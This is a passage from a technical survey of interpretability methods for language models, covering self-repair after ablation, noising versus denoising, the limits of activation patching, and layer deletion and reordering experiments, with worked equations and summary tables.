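One study measured the importance of each layer in two ways on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is the amount that a layer's attention or MLP output adds to the logit of the model's top token, with the final normalisation factor held fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when the output is replaced with the same layer's output from another prompt and all later layers recompute. Each such ablation used 15 replacement prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large because an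 ablation also deprives later layers of their input.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues recomputed the direct effect of every later layer after each ablation. In one example, ablating attention in layer 18 increased the contribution of attention in layer 20 and left the other attention layers almost unchanged. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. The late MLPs also compensated, by lowering the top token's logit less than they normally do. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit.

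A toy model shows the difference between the two responses. Let the output be y = x + f, where x normally equals the input u and f comes from a later component. Setting x to 0 leaves y unchanged under either of these rules:

erasure: f = −x, so y is always 0

self-repair: f = 0 while x = u, and f = u otherwise, so y is always u

With erasure, a later component cancels whatever x contributes, so removing x also removes the cancellation. With self-repair, a dormant component becomes active when x is removed. In both cases, an ablation of x that measures only the output y gives a null result. In Chinchilla, the balance between erasure and self-repair changed with depth. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the direct effect of the ablated attention layer and the later compensation explained 92% of the variance, and almost all of the compensation came from MLPs erasing less.

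### Repair by normalisation and by single neurons

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the measurement to individual heads and ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3, which is the actual change (−0.2) minus the expected change (−0.5). Experiments measured this in several model families, using a million tokens of training data for Pythia-1B, and concentrated on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. The models repaired the loss of many heads in later layers, but only partly and very unevenly. For the same head, there was almost no repair on some tokens, while on others the model did better without the head.

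Some of the repaired heads were in the last layer of Pythia models, which run attention and the MLP in parallel, so no head or MLP comes after them. The repair there comes from the final normalisation, which divides the residual vector by a factor S proportional to its length. Ablating a head usually shortens the vector. The new factor S′ is then smaller, which enlarges everything that remains:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

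Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in length offsets more than half of the drop. Across many layers, normalisation made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication. The type of ablation affects how often the vector shortens. For one head in Pythia-160M, zero ablation shortened it on every token tested, and resample ablation did so on 91% of them.

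Individual MLP neurons also contribute to the repair. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.3. A few such neurons often account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, the neuron with the largest contribution made up for 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But different neurons contribute on different prompts, and in Pythia-160M no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Researchers therefore can't expect to find a fixed set of backup neurons for each head.

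Rushing and Nanda also offer a speculative explanation for self-repair, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a provisional guess, and each layer updates it to reduce its error. Several heads can therefore perform the same task. The earliest one also signals that the task is done, and without that signal a later head performs it instead. As evidence, they found that the backup name movers start copying names when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. However, induction heads and previous-token heads did not seem to have backups.

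### Repair in proportion to the signal removed

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu propose that the components that appear to compensate already oppose the answer in the intact model, and that their opposition weakens in proportion to the signal an ablation removes. If so, nothing would need to switch on. They varied the size of the intervention because an ordinary ablation compares only two points, which cannot distinguish a sudden switch from a steady change.

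Their main task was to judge whether a factual statement is true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the attribute it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. Let a core neuron have activation a on a prompt and a′ on its partner, with m halfway between them. Setting the neuron to a value v then gives the dose

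λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the model intact, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron the activation it has on the other statement in the pair. Suppose the neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Setting it to 4 gives a dose of 0, but zero ablation gives a dose of −2, well past a full reversal. If the two activations were 4.5 and 3.5, zero ablation would give a dose of −8. A standard ablation therefore applies a dose that varies between pairs of prompts and that the researcher does not choose.

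At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contribution E of a later component. This is the drop in the score for the right verdict when the component takes the value it has on the partner prompt, with the partner's core shifted by the mirror-image dose. Their law is

E(λ) = own + γλ

The "own" term does not depend on the core, and γ is the strength of the component's coupling to the core. A component with negative γ is called a counterweight, and one with positive γ is called a relay. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B has own = −0.33 and γ = −0.73 on true statements. Its fitted contribution is −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 at a dose of 0, and +0.40 at a dose of −1. After a large enough ablation, the neuron supports the verdict it used to oppose. It then looks like a backup that has switched on, but its contribution changes with dose at the same rate throughout.

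Ahmad and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They selected 81 later components, mostly smaller than a head or an MLP, whose output weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero; 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 explained 65% to 91% of the variance at doses of ½ and −½, depending on the model. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in the components they checked.

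Another test used the IOI circuit, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Seven of the ten later heads followed the law, all as counterweights. Five of these were backup name movers, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13. The negative name mover 10.7 had by far the strongest coupling, at −0.89. Of the three heads that did not follow the law, two showed no measurable response, and 11.10 had a curved response that became straight when the core also included 10.7.

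The evidence for an exactly linear response is limited. The additional doses lie between the fitted ones, and a quadratic curve predicted them better than the line did. Beyond a full reversal, the response levels off. The ratio of counterweights to relays also depends on how the components were selected, and the experiments cover only two tasks.

A straight line does not rule out backups either. A component with own = 0.5 and γ = −0.5 contributes nothing in the intact model and 0.5 when the core's signal is gone, as a backup would. The results are therefore better evidence against a sudden switch than against backups in general. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that released opposition is only part of the explanation. With ten heads ablated in GPT-2 XL, total repair was 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from components outside both the ablated set and the known suppression heads.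 With twenty or more heads ablated, the repair from these outside components was at least twice as large as the release of suppression. They might still respond in proportion to the dose, which the comparison does not test.

### Why restoring and corrupting a component disagree

Compensation also affects the choice between denoising and noising. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the two operations measure different quantities. Write a for the clean prompt, a′ for the corrupted one, and M(a) for a component's output on the clean prompt. Y(a, M(a′)) is then the logit difference when the model runs on the clean prompt with that one output corrupted. Denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE), which is the indirect effect in Pearl's definition, and noising measures what they call the natural indirect effect (NIE):

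PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives the interaction:

INT = NIE − PIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′)

So NIE = PIE + INT. The interaction, INT, is how much the component's effect depends on whether the rest of the model receives clean or corrupted input. The next table gives invented logit differences for a component with a strong backup.

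| | Component corrupted | Component clean |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the model clean | 3.8 | 4 |
| Rest of the model corrupted | 0 | 3 |

The PIE is 3 − 0 = 3, so the component alone can restore three quarters of the total effect. The NIE is 4 − 3.8 = 0.2, because a backup supplies nearly the whole answer when the component fails. The interaction is 0.2 − 3 = −2.8. A researcher who used only noising would dismiss the component, even though it can do most of the task alone.

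On 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, name mover head 9.9 in GPT-2 small had a PIE of 2.575, an interaction of −2.281 and an NIE of 0.294. It ranked first among the model's 144 heads by PIE but twelfth by NIE.

The interaction depends on how far the two prompts move the model's states and how strongly the later layers bend the result:

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output, δ_B is the change in everything else that reaches the residual stream at that point, and H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the logit difference, averaged over the states between the four runs. If the later layers simply add the two changes, H̄ is zero, and noising and denoising agree. They also nearly agree when the prompts are very similar, as the rank correlations between the heads' PIE and NIE show.

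| Task and contrast | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, the two names exchanged | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

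Ranking heads by PIE instead of NIE doesn't solve the problem. The IOI circuit contains nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads, which detect that "John" appears twice and pass this information on. All nine rank in the top 26 by NIE, but only one does by PIE, at 19th. The corrupted prompt has no repeated name, so restoring one head early in the chain doesn't give the later heads enough of the information they need. NIE, however, ranks the four backup heads that resemble name movers too low, between 15th and 128th, while PIE ranks them between 4th and 12th.

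Using very similar prompts reduces the interaction but can also hide part of the mechanism. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues exchanged the two names, both prompts contained a repeated name, and all four induction heads fell out of the top 26 by NIE. Researchers often check circuit-finding methods on transformers compiled from short programs. These tests can miss problems caused by the interaction, which was practically zero everywhere in 99 of 129 such models.

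### Finding the other component

A head's INT describes its interaction with the rest of the model as a whole, so it doesn't identify the backup. For that, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablate two components together:

cross-interaction = effect of ablating both − effect of ablating A − effect of ablating B

For components that help the task, a positive value suggests that each can compensate for the loss of the other. A negative value suggests that they work in series, since disrupting both then does little more harm than disrupting one. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and one of the nine heads that detect the repeated name had negative values, as expected from the known circuit.

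The results for the backups were less expected. Three of the four backups that resemble name movers (10.10, 10.1 and 9.0) had about the same effect with or without the name movers, so they seem to be regular contributors. Head 10.2, with an INT of only −0.07, was a clearer backup, because its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 without the name movers. Head 11.2 changed from hurting task performance to helping it.

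Whole groups of heads can interact even more strongly. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been ablated, because those heads were then pushing the model towards the wrong name.

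### What patching one head at a time cannot detect

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show why patching one head at a time generally cannot determine whether a name mover would contribute the same amount after a change to an S-inhibition head.

Summarise the upstream head's output by a number p and the downstream head's by q, with both at 0 in the clean run. Suppose the downstream head recomputes to q = 2p whenever p changes. Two hypotheses about the logit difference are

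additive: Y = p + q

interacting: Y = p + q + p(q − 2p)

| Experiment | p | q | Additive | Interacting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch the upstream head, let the downstream head recompute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Patch the downstream head | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch the upstream head, hold the downstream head at its clean output | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Patch both heads | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

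The two hypotheses predict the same result for every ordinary single-head patch, whatever the size of the change, because the extra term is zero in both cases. Its factor p is zero when only the downstream head changes, and its factor q − 2p is zero when the downstream head recomputes. Patching one site at a time cannot detect 30.0% of the possible dimensions with two sites, or 71.4% with five, if the true relationship may be any polynomial up to the third degree and every connection is linear.

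Connections in trained models aren't exactly linear, so single-site patching is never completely blind to these interactions. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, each with a pair of attention outputs. They used the connection to predict which interaction would be hardest to detect with single-site patching, then compared its mean squared size on the states reached by patching one site and by patching both together. In 171 of the 185 runs, it was more than ten times larger when they patched both. This measures how visible such an interaction would be, not whether the model has one. They designed the analysis after collecting the data.

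To test for an interaction directly, they run the two missing experiments. With Y(u, v) for the result when the upstream head has output u and the downstream head has output v, and 0 standing for a head's clean output, the four-point contrast is

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

It is zero if the downstream head has the same effect before and after the upstream change. In the table, it is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 under the additive hypothesis and 1 − (−1) − 1 + 0 = 1 under the interacting one.

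Kadu and colleagues applied the test to the connection from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, which gave 31 usable combinations of head pair and prompt. In the median case, changing the S-inhibition head altered the name mover's effect by a root-mean-square average of only 2.62% of its typical size over 256 joint states. Individual states deviated more, with a median worst case of 17.4%. In a preregistered replication on 24 new prompts, the contrast was again below both size limits in all eight sentence templates. The planned comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most control values were too close to numerical noise.

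This supports adding up the effects of these two kinds of heads, but it covers only one part of their relationship. S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend, and the test blocks that route by fixing the name mover's output. The small contrast is also compatible with the large INT of head 9.9, because INT measures that head's interaction with the entire rest of the model, including any backups.

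### Pathways that only a patch activates

Intervening on several components at once makes the model more likely to enter a state it never reaches on real text. Rushing and Nanda warn that some apparent self-repair may be a side effect of such states. They recommend either holding the normalisation factor fixed during an ablation or avoiding zero ablation, and suggest path patching as another option.

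Patching only part of a state carries a particular risk. To isolate one feature, researchers often replace a state only along a chosen direction v, a vector of length 1, and leave everything else in place:

patched state = original state + (donor's projection on v − original's projection on v) × v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how patching along a single direction can create an effect that the component does not normally have. Suppose a state has two coordinates. The first differs between the prompts, but no later layer reads it. Later layers read the second, but it is zero on both prompts. The donor state is (2, 0) and the original is (0, 0). Replacing the whole state gives (2, 0), which leaves the output unchanged. But patching along the diagonal direction (1/√2, 1/√2) gives (1, 1). This makes the second coordinate active, so the output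 changes as if the patch had found a feature the model uses.

An MLP's hidden layer has many such directions because it is typically four times as wide as the residual stream, so its output matrix must discard at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions. On the IOI task, Makelov and colleagues used gradient descent to find a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of a name, even though that layer contributes almost nothing to the circuit. Patching along this direction lowered the logit difference by 46.7%. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares this with patching the whole MLP, which raised the logit difference by 8%.

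Makelov and colleagues also show that patching a single direction is roughly equivalent to the kind of weight edit ROME makes. An edit can therefore insert a fact through a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored it. This may explain why Hase and colleagues found successful edits in layers that tracing had not identified.

These results could also mean that the component contains two real representations of the feature whose effects normally cancel, and that the patch changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept that this reading is mathematically equivalent, but think it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would contain such a pair. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that effects produced through dormant pathways can still be meaningful. *Whose Effect Is It?* counters that replacing the whole state leaves the dormant part unchanged, so the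 network does not produce this effect itself.

A much larger effect from patching the direction than from patching the whole state suggests an illusion but doesn't prove one. The direction that Makelov and colleagues validated as carrying position information also had a larger effect than its whole state. A patched vector of normal length doesn't rule out an illusion either. *Whose Effect Is It?* shows that a learned patch can activate a dormant pathway with a change no larger than the natural difference between the two prompts. A more specific check is to remove the part of v that later weights map to zero and patch again. In the two-coordinate example, this leaves only the second coordinate, which is the same in both prompts, so the effect disappears.

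### Joint tests for a proposed chain

Gong and colleagues search for backups by ablating the known components and then measuring how much the effect of each other component grows:

growth = size of its effect with the known components ablated − size of its effect in the intact model

On the IOI task, this score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score that used only the intact model. The rate was only about 40% when other sets of three heads were ablated, even though the damage was similar, so disrupting the model in general does not reveal the backups. The evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. The score's ranking agreed with the measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

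For a chain from the vector at "Needle" to a head at "downtown", a careful study would add these tests to the single interventions:

1. Run all four combinations of clean and corrupted component with clean and corrupted prompt, and report the PIE, the NIE and their difference. A component that scores highly on either measure stays in the analysis.
2. Ablate the component at several strengths, not just one, and record which later components change. A smooth response suggests a coupling that was already active, while a sudden jump suggests a switch.
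3. Repeat the ablation with those later components held at their clean outputs, then with the normalisation factor held fixed. The additional loss in each case is the repair they had supplied.
4. Ablate the strongest components together and sweep the rest of the model again for components whose effects have grown.
5. Change both ends of each proposed link. The four-point test, with the downstream output fixed, shows whether the two effects add up. A separate run in which the downstream head recomputes shows whether the upstream state changes what that head writes.

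Testing all pairs among 26 heads would require 325 joint ablations per prompt, so researchers should first test the pairs connected in the proposed chain, then pairs of components that appear to serve the same function.

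## What the middle layers contribute

Testing components in pairs works if a researcher already has a short list of them. Such a list is hard to draw up for the middle of a deep network, because many layers there give similar patching results and many components have small effects. Researchers have therefore also deleted, reordered and bypassed whole layers.

Suppose a 48-layer model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown". Layer 20 might perform a needed step, such as retrieving the city or copying it to the position of "downtown". It might refine the prediction by slightly strengthening an existing signal. Or it might add nothing relevant, and the residual stream just carries the information past it. The table lists the expected result in each case.

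| Intervention | Needed step | Refinement | Carrying only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the full residual state after layer 20 | Can be large | Can be large | Can be large |
| Restore only what layer 20 adds | Large recovery | Small recovery | No recovery |
| Delete layer 20 | Answer lost | Answer slightly less likely | No change |
| Delete several such layers | Answer lost | Damage builds up | No change |
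| Swap layers 20 and 21 | Answer lost if layer 21 needs layer 20's output | Little change | No change |

When a layer is ablated, later layers can partly compensate for the loss. This self-repair can make a layer that performs a necessary step look as if it only refines the prediction. Averaging over prompts can have the same effect if the layer is necessary for only a few of them.

### Carrying information and computing it

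The first row is the same in all three cases because the residual state contains everything that earlier layers wrote. Suppose that restoring the vector at "downtown" recovers 10% of the logit difference after layer 18 and 85% after either layer 19 or layer 20. The jump shows that useful information reached this position in layer 19, but the equal scores do not show what layer 20 does. If layer 20 adds nothing, the vectors before and after it are identical and must have the same effect. If it performs an indispensable step, a clean vector inserted after layer 19 still passes through layer 20, which performs that step on it, so the recovery is also 85%.

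Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, measured such a curve in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. They swapped residual states between sentences that use a word such as "bank" in two unrelated senses, and counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens then matched those of the donor sentence. The match was 23% to 34% in early layers, 66% to 79% in middle layers and at least 95% in late ones. Late states therefore determine the output, but the curve would look the same if late layers only carried a distinction that earlier layers had made. Their ablation has the same limitation, because setting the whole residual state to zero also erases what every earlier layer contributed.

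Deleting, or skipping, a layer is more specific, because it removes only what that layer adds and leaves the rest of the stream intact.

### Deleting and reordering layers

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports an early test of deleting single layers. Only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text.

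Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, extended the test to GPT-2 and Pythia models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. On a million tokens of general text, they deleted one layer at a time or swapped two neighbouring layers. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic, and so was swapping the last two layers in the Pythia models.

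Swapping two neighbouring layers keeps both layers' contributions but stops the upper layer from using the lower one's output. In the middle of the network, swapping layers did less harm than deleting them. This suggests that neighbouring middle layers make useful contributions but seldom depend on their order.

Lad and colleagues proposed four stages of inference based on these and other measurements. In the first, attention to nearby words joins tokens into units such as full names. In the second, the model builds up features of these units but makes little progress towards a prediction. In the third, which begins around the midpoint, it starts to turn the features into candidate next tokens, with the help of neurons that promote particular tokens. These neurons are most common about 85% of the way through the layers. In the fourth, which covers the last few layers, neurons that suppress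 tokens outnumber those that promote them.

The deletions show that the first and last layers differ from the middle ones, but the evidence for a boundary between the second and third stages comes mainly from the logit lens and counts of neuron types. These measurements show the order of the stages, but not whether the third depends on the second. Lad and colleagues call the boundaries fuzzy and note that the stages are averages over many tokens. They also used zero ablation, and GPT-2's training with dropout may have made it unusually robust to deletions.

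Tests on general text may miss steps that a model needs, because grammar or nearby words determine many next tokens. A layer that matters only for recalling landmarks, for example, would barely affect the average. Csordás and colleagues note that Gromov and colleagues could remove half of a model's layers without much effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but not without harming performance on mathematics. Other studies of layer interventions found the same exception, as expected if calculations need intermediate results in a certain order.

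### Do harder problems use more layers?

Csordás and colleagues therefore looked for these intermediate results in mathematics problems. In the experiments on Llama 3.1 70B described above, they found that second-half layers matter for the next token but depend little on one another. To test whether these layers also prepare information for later tokens, they skipped a layer at every position up to a chosen one and measured the changes only at the positions after it. Skipping second-half layers had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. Most upper layers thus seem to contribute to the prediction at the current position rather than at later ones.

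Next, they tested whether harder problems shift the work to deeper layers. If e(l) is the importance of layer l, measured by its effect on future tokens, then

depth score = Σ l × e(l) / Σ e(l)

If layers 10, 20 and 30 had importances of 3, 2 and 1, the score would be 100/6, or about 17. It rises when later layers matter more. The score did not increase with the difficulty of problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, or with the number of hops in questions from the MQuAKE dataset.

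Csordás and colleagues conclude that the model does not break problems down and build on the partial results in deeper layers. The evidence is limited because they used only 20 examples for each level. The score also averages over the whole network, so an extra step that occupied two or three of the model's 80 layers would hardly change it.

The researchers also trained linear maps to predict the states of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar work over more layers. However, two models can hold similar information at the same relative depth without computing it in the same way. The architecture also allows a model to use extra depth, since small transformers the researchers trained from scratch on mathematics used more layers for later steps.

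Zhang and colleagues, who measured dependence between layers in Qwen3-8B-Base, attribute a larger role to the middle layers. They built sequences that follow the same rule in different words, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". A probe trained on one vocabulary identified the rule in the other most accurately when given what the middle layers add to the residual stream. The probe received each layer's addition, not the full state, so it couldn't rely on information that earlier layers wrote. Its accuracy still doesn't show that the model uses the rule.

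In one ablation experiment, researchers ranked attention heads by whether pairs of heads carried information jointly or each held the same information separately. In Gemma3-12B-IT, removing the heads that carried information jointly lowered accuracy most, removing random heads lowered it less, and removing the heads that held the same information separately lowered it least. Because the heads that carry information jointly cluster in the middle layers, the right control would be to remove random heads from those same layers. Without that control, the result may reflect the importance of the middle layers rather than the importance of carrying information jointly.

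### When the context stops mattering

Deleting a layer removes its work at the current token and at all earlier ones. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) changed only the earlier tokens' states, in four models with 32 layers each. In one experiment, they froze these states at layer k, so all higher layers read the same vectors. In another, they replaced the states at layer k with random vectors of the same length. The table shows roughly the layer from which each change no longer lowered performance.

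| Task | Model | Freezing harmless from | Noise harmless from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries | Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B, Yi-6B | Layer 15 | Layers 20–25 |
| Sums with single digits | Llemma-7B | Layer 16 | Top 10% of layers |
| Questions about a paragraph | Llama2-7B | Layer 20 | Layers 25–27 |
| Questions about a paragraph | Yi-6B | Layer 25 | Never fully |
| Questions about a paragraph | Mistral-7B | Layer 30 | Never fully |

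Freezing the earlier tokens' states tests whether they need more processing, while replacing them with noise tests whether the current token still uses them. In questions about capitals, the earlier tokens need no more processing after about layer 15, but the current token continues to use them for another five to ten layers. When Ben-Artzy and Schwartz replaced the state at "Italy" with the one for "France", the models answered "Paris" if the swap came early enough, but "Rome" if it came in the top third of the layers.

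Arithmetic again seemed to be an exception. Noise was harmful until almost the last layers, and skipping attention from any layer onwards reduced accuracy to chance. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) found that a model can add three numbers with far less attention. In Llama-3-8B, they replaced each token's state after the first 15 layers with its average over prompts with the same token in that position but different numbers elsewhere. The state for "42" could then contain information about 42 but not about the other numbers in the sum. In the next two layers, only the last token could attend to the others. After that, it could attend only to itself and the special start-of-text marker.

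This restricted model gave the right answer for 99.5% of the A + B + C sums that the full model got right. Extending the waiting period from 15 to 16 layers made accuracy collapse. When multiplying two numbers, the restricted model kept 71% of the correct answers, and only 50% in Llama-3.1-8B, so two layers of reading are not enough for every operation.

The start marker may explain part of the disagreement. Mamidanna and colleagues found that blocking attention to it severely impaired performance, even though it contains no information about the sum. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz overwrote this first token along with the others, and when they skipped attention, the model lost access to it. Their arithmetic results may therefore partly reflect the loss of the marker, although the two studies also used different models and sums.

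*Shallow Prefill, Deep Decoding* (Oh, Jeon et al., 2026) tested a similar restriction in a model fine-tuned to adapt to it. Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned with prompt tokens available only in the lower 24 of its 32 layers, while the tokens it generated still used all 32. When the start marker remained available in all layers, the average score on 11 benchmarks was 51.2, compared with 51.4 for a model fine-tuned without the restriction. When the marker was restricted too, the average was 49.1. Mathematics scores fell sharply when prompt tokens were available only in the lower 16 layers. Because of the fine-tuning, these results show how well a model can learn to work without prompt tokens in its upper layers, but not whether the original model uses them there.

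Copying shows that context can still matter after the midpoint. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers, to repeat a name from its prompt. They let the final position read the name only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 layers. Every window in the first half failed completely. With 8-layer windows, success peaked around layer 20. With 8- or 10-layer windows, it dropped sharply around layer 24 and partly recovered near the end, while with 12-layer windows it was highest near the end. Blocking attention to the name in 8-layer windows also did the most harm around layer 20 and near the end. The experiment covers only one simple task, with 100 names and five prompt templates, but it is enough to show that late layers can do more than refine an answer that earlier layers have already produced.

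*RidgeFill* (Johnston and Smith, 2026), a method for processing long prompts faster, points to the same exception. It uses a linear map to predict the input to each upper layer from a lower layer's state, and skips the rest of the upper layer's computation for most prompt tokens. In the 64-layer Qwen3.8-27B, the maps started from layer 16 and replaced the full computation for 54% to 67% of the prompt. The most recent and most attended tokens were still processed in full, and scores on two long-context benchmarks fell by 1.2 to 1.4 points, which is within the margin of error.

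Before Johnston and Smith exempted such tokens, the model often retrieved a number from the prompt with only its last digit wrong. The damage was concentrated in strings the model had to copy exactly, so average performance can hide a large effect on a few tokens. The maps also perform a linear transformation of their own, so their success doesn't mean that the upper layers pass these tokens' states on unchanged.

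### Several routes to the same fact

The freezing experiments treat a range of layers as a block. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) examines which individual layers must process a subject before the model can state a fact about it. For each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the study used 2,000 CounterFact prompts with one-token answers that the model got right.

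Their example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with the answer "German". The procedure has two parts:

1. **Lock.** Copy the state at "Angela Merkel" from one layer into all higher layers at the same positions. The earliest layer at which the model still answers "German" sets an upper limit for the search.
2. **Isolate.** Choose a path, such as layers 4 and 8. Give layer 4 the raw embedding of "Angela Merkel", and give layer 8 the output of layer 4. At every other layer below 8, insert the states from a run on "Bill Gates", whose mother tongue is English.

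If the model still answers "German", it did not need the bypassed layers to process Merkel's name. Later words can still attend to the name at those layers, but they get only information about Gates. The search starts from the embedding, always tries the longest jump first, and continues from each layer it reaches until the subject needs no further processing. To look for an alternative path, Hochman and colleagues repeat the search without the upper limit, which allows longer jumps into deeper layers.

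The table gives averages, with layers numbered from 0 and the embedding left out of the counts.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Last layer of the primary path | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Number of layers in the primary path | 4.9 | 7.0 |
| Primary paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
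| Last layer of the alternative path | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Number of layers in the alternative path | 8.5 | 9.5 |

Retrieval typically takes several layers, so no single layer holds the fact in a usable form. The evidence for gaps in the primary path is strong in Qwen but modest in Llama, where two thirds of the paths skip no layers and the average path skips only 0.7. The evidence for redundancy is similar in both models. About a third of the prompts also had a working hybrid path, which began with layers from the primary path and ended with those from the alternative one.

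The single vector at the end of a path does not always contain everything the model needs. When Hochman and colleagues inserted the path's final state into all later layers but used Gates states in all earlier ones, the model failed on 44.5% of primary paths in Llama and 56% in Qwen. In these cases, later words also depended on subject information from layers along the path. Information therefore moves between positions before the subject's representation is complete as well as after.

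These results suggest that retrieving facts involves more than one block of middle layers. The primary paths end early in the network, and middle layers can retrieve the fact when a patch bypasses the early ones. Hochman and colleagues suggest that this could explain why the layers where edits succeed differ from those that causal tracing identifies. An edit may work at any step the subject's representation has to pass through, regardless of where the model stores the fact.

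Hochman and colleagues leave open whether the model uses the alternative paths in an ordinary run. Each jump gives a layer an input from much lower in the network, which never happens naturally and might activate a dormant pathway. The search also tries many jumps and needs only one to succeed. In a control without the Gates states, path lengths barely changed, but the alternative path in Llama ended at layer 17.7 on average instead of 13.9, so its location depends partly on the intervention. Saynova and colleagues also found that CounterFact mixes recall with guessing. Guesses might need less processing than real recall, which would shorten the average path.

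### Ordered stages or interchangeable layers?

The best evidence for ordered stages comes from narrow tasks with sharp transitions. Sums in Llama-3-8B depend on information moving at layer 15, and in the calendar task of Arora and colleagues, a representation of the answer near layer 18 depends on an earlier representation of the interval. The evidence for redundancy is broader, ranging from general text to thousands of facts, but it relies on averages or on artificial routes through the network.

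The two views are compatible if groups of layers work in order and the layers within each group are redundant. Several interchangeable layers could build up information about the Space Needle before a narrower set copies the city to the token "downtown". This arrangement fits the factual-recall results better than either a strict sequence of single layers or a network in which any layer can do any job. Three experiments would test this explanation more directly.

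The first test is to swap layers within a proposed stage and across its boundary. For the sums, a researcher could swap two layers below layer 15, then two layers the same distance apart on either side of it. If the stages are ordered, the second swap should do much more damage. The researcher should choose pairs whose deletion does similar harm, so that a difference between the swaps reflects the layers' order and not their importance.

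A second experiment would delete a middle layer and measure both the answer and the city signal in a later state. Holding later components at their clean outputs would prevent self-repair from hiding the loss. Deleting a layer that performs a needed step should remove most of the signal, while deleting one of many refining layers should remove only a little. If the signal disappears only when several layers are deleted together, those layers can probably substitute for one another.

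The third experiment would test the alternative paths without any jumps between layers. In an otherwise normal run on the Merkel prompt, the researcher would replace what the primary path's layers add at Merkel's name with what they add for Gates. If the answer stays "German" until the alternative path's additions are replaced too, the model has a working backup. If the first replacement alone changes the answer to "English", the alternative path may exist only under patching. Replacing only the alternative path's additions would show whether the model also relies on those layers when the primary path is intact.

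## Repeating a trace on other prompts and other models

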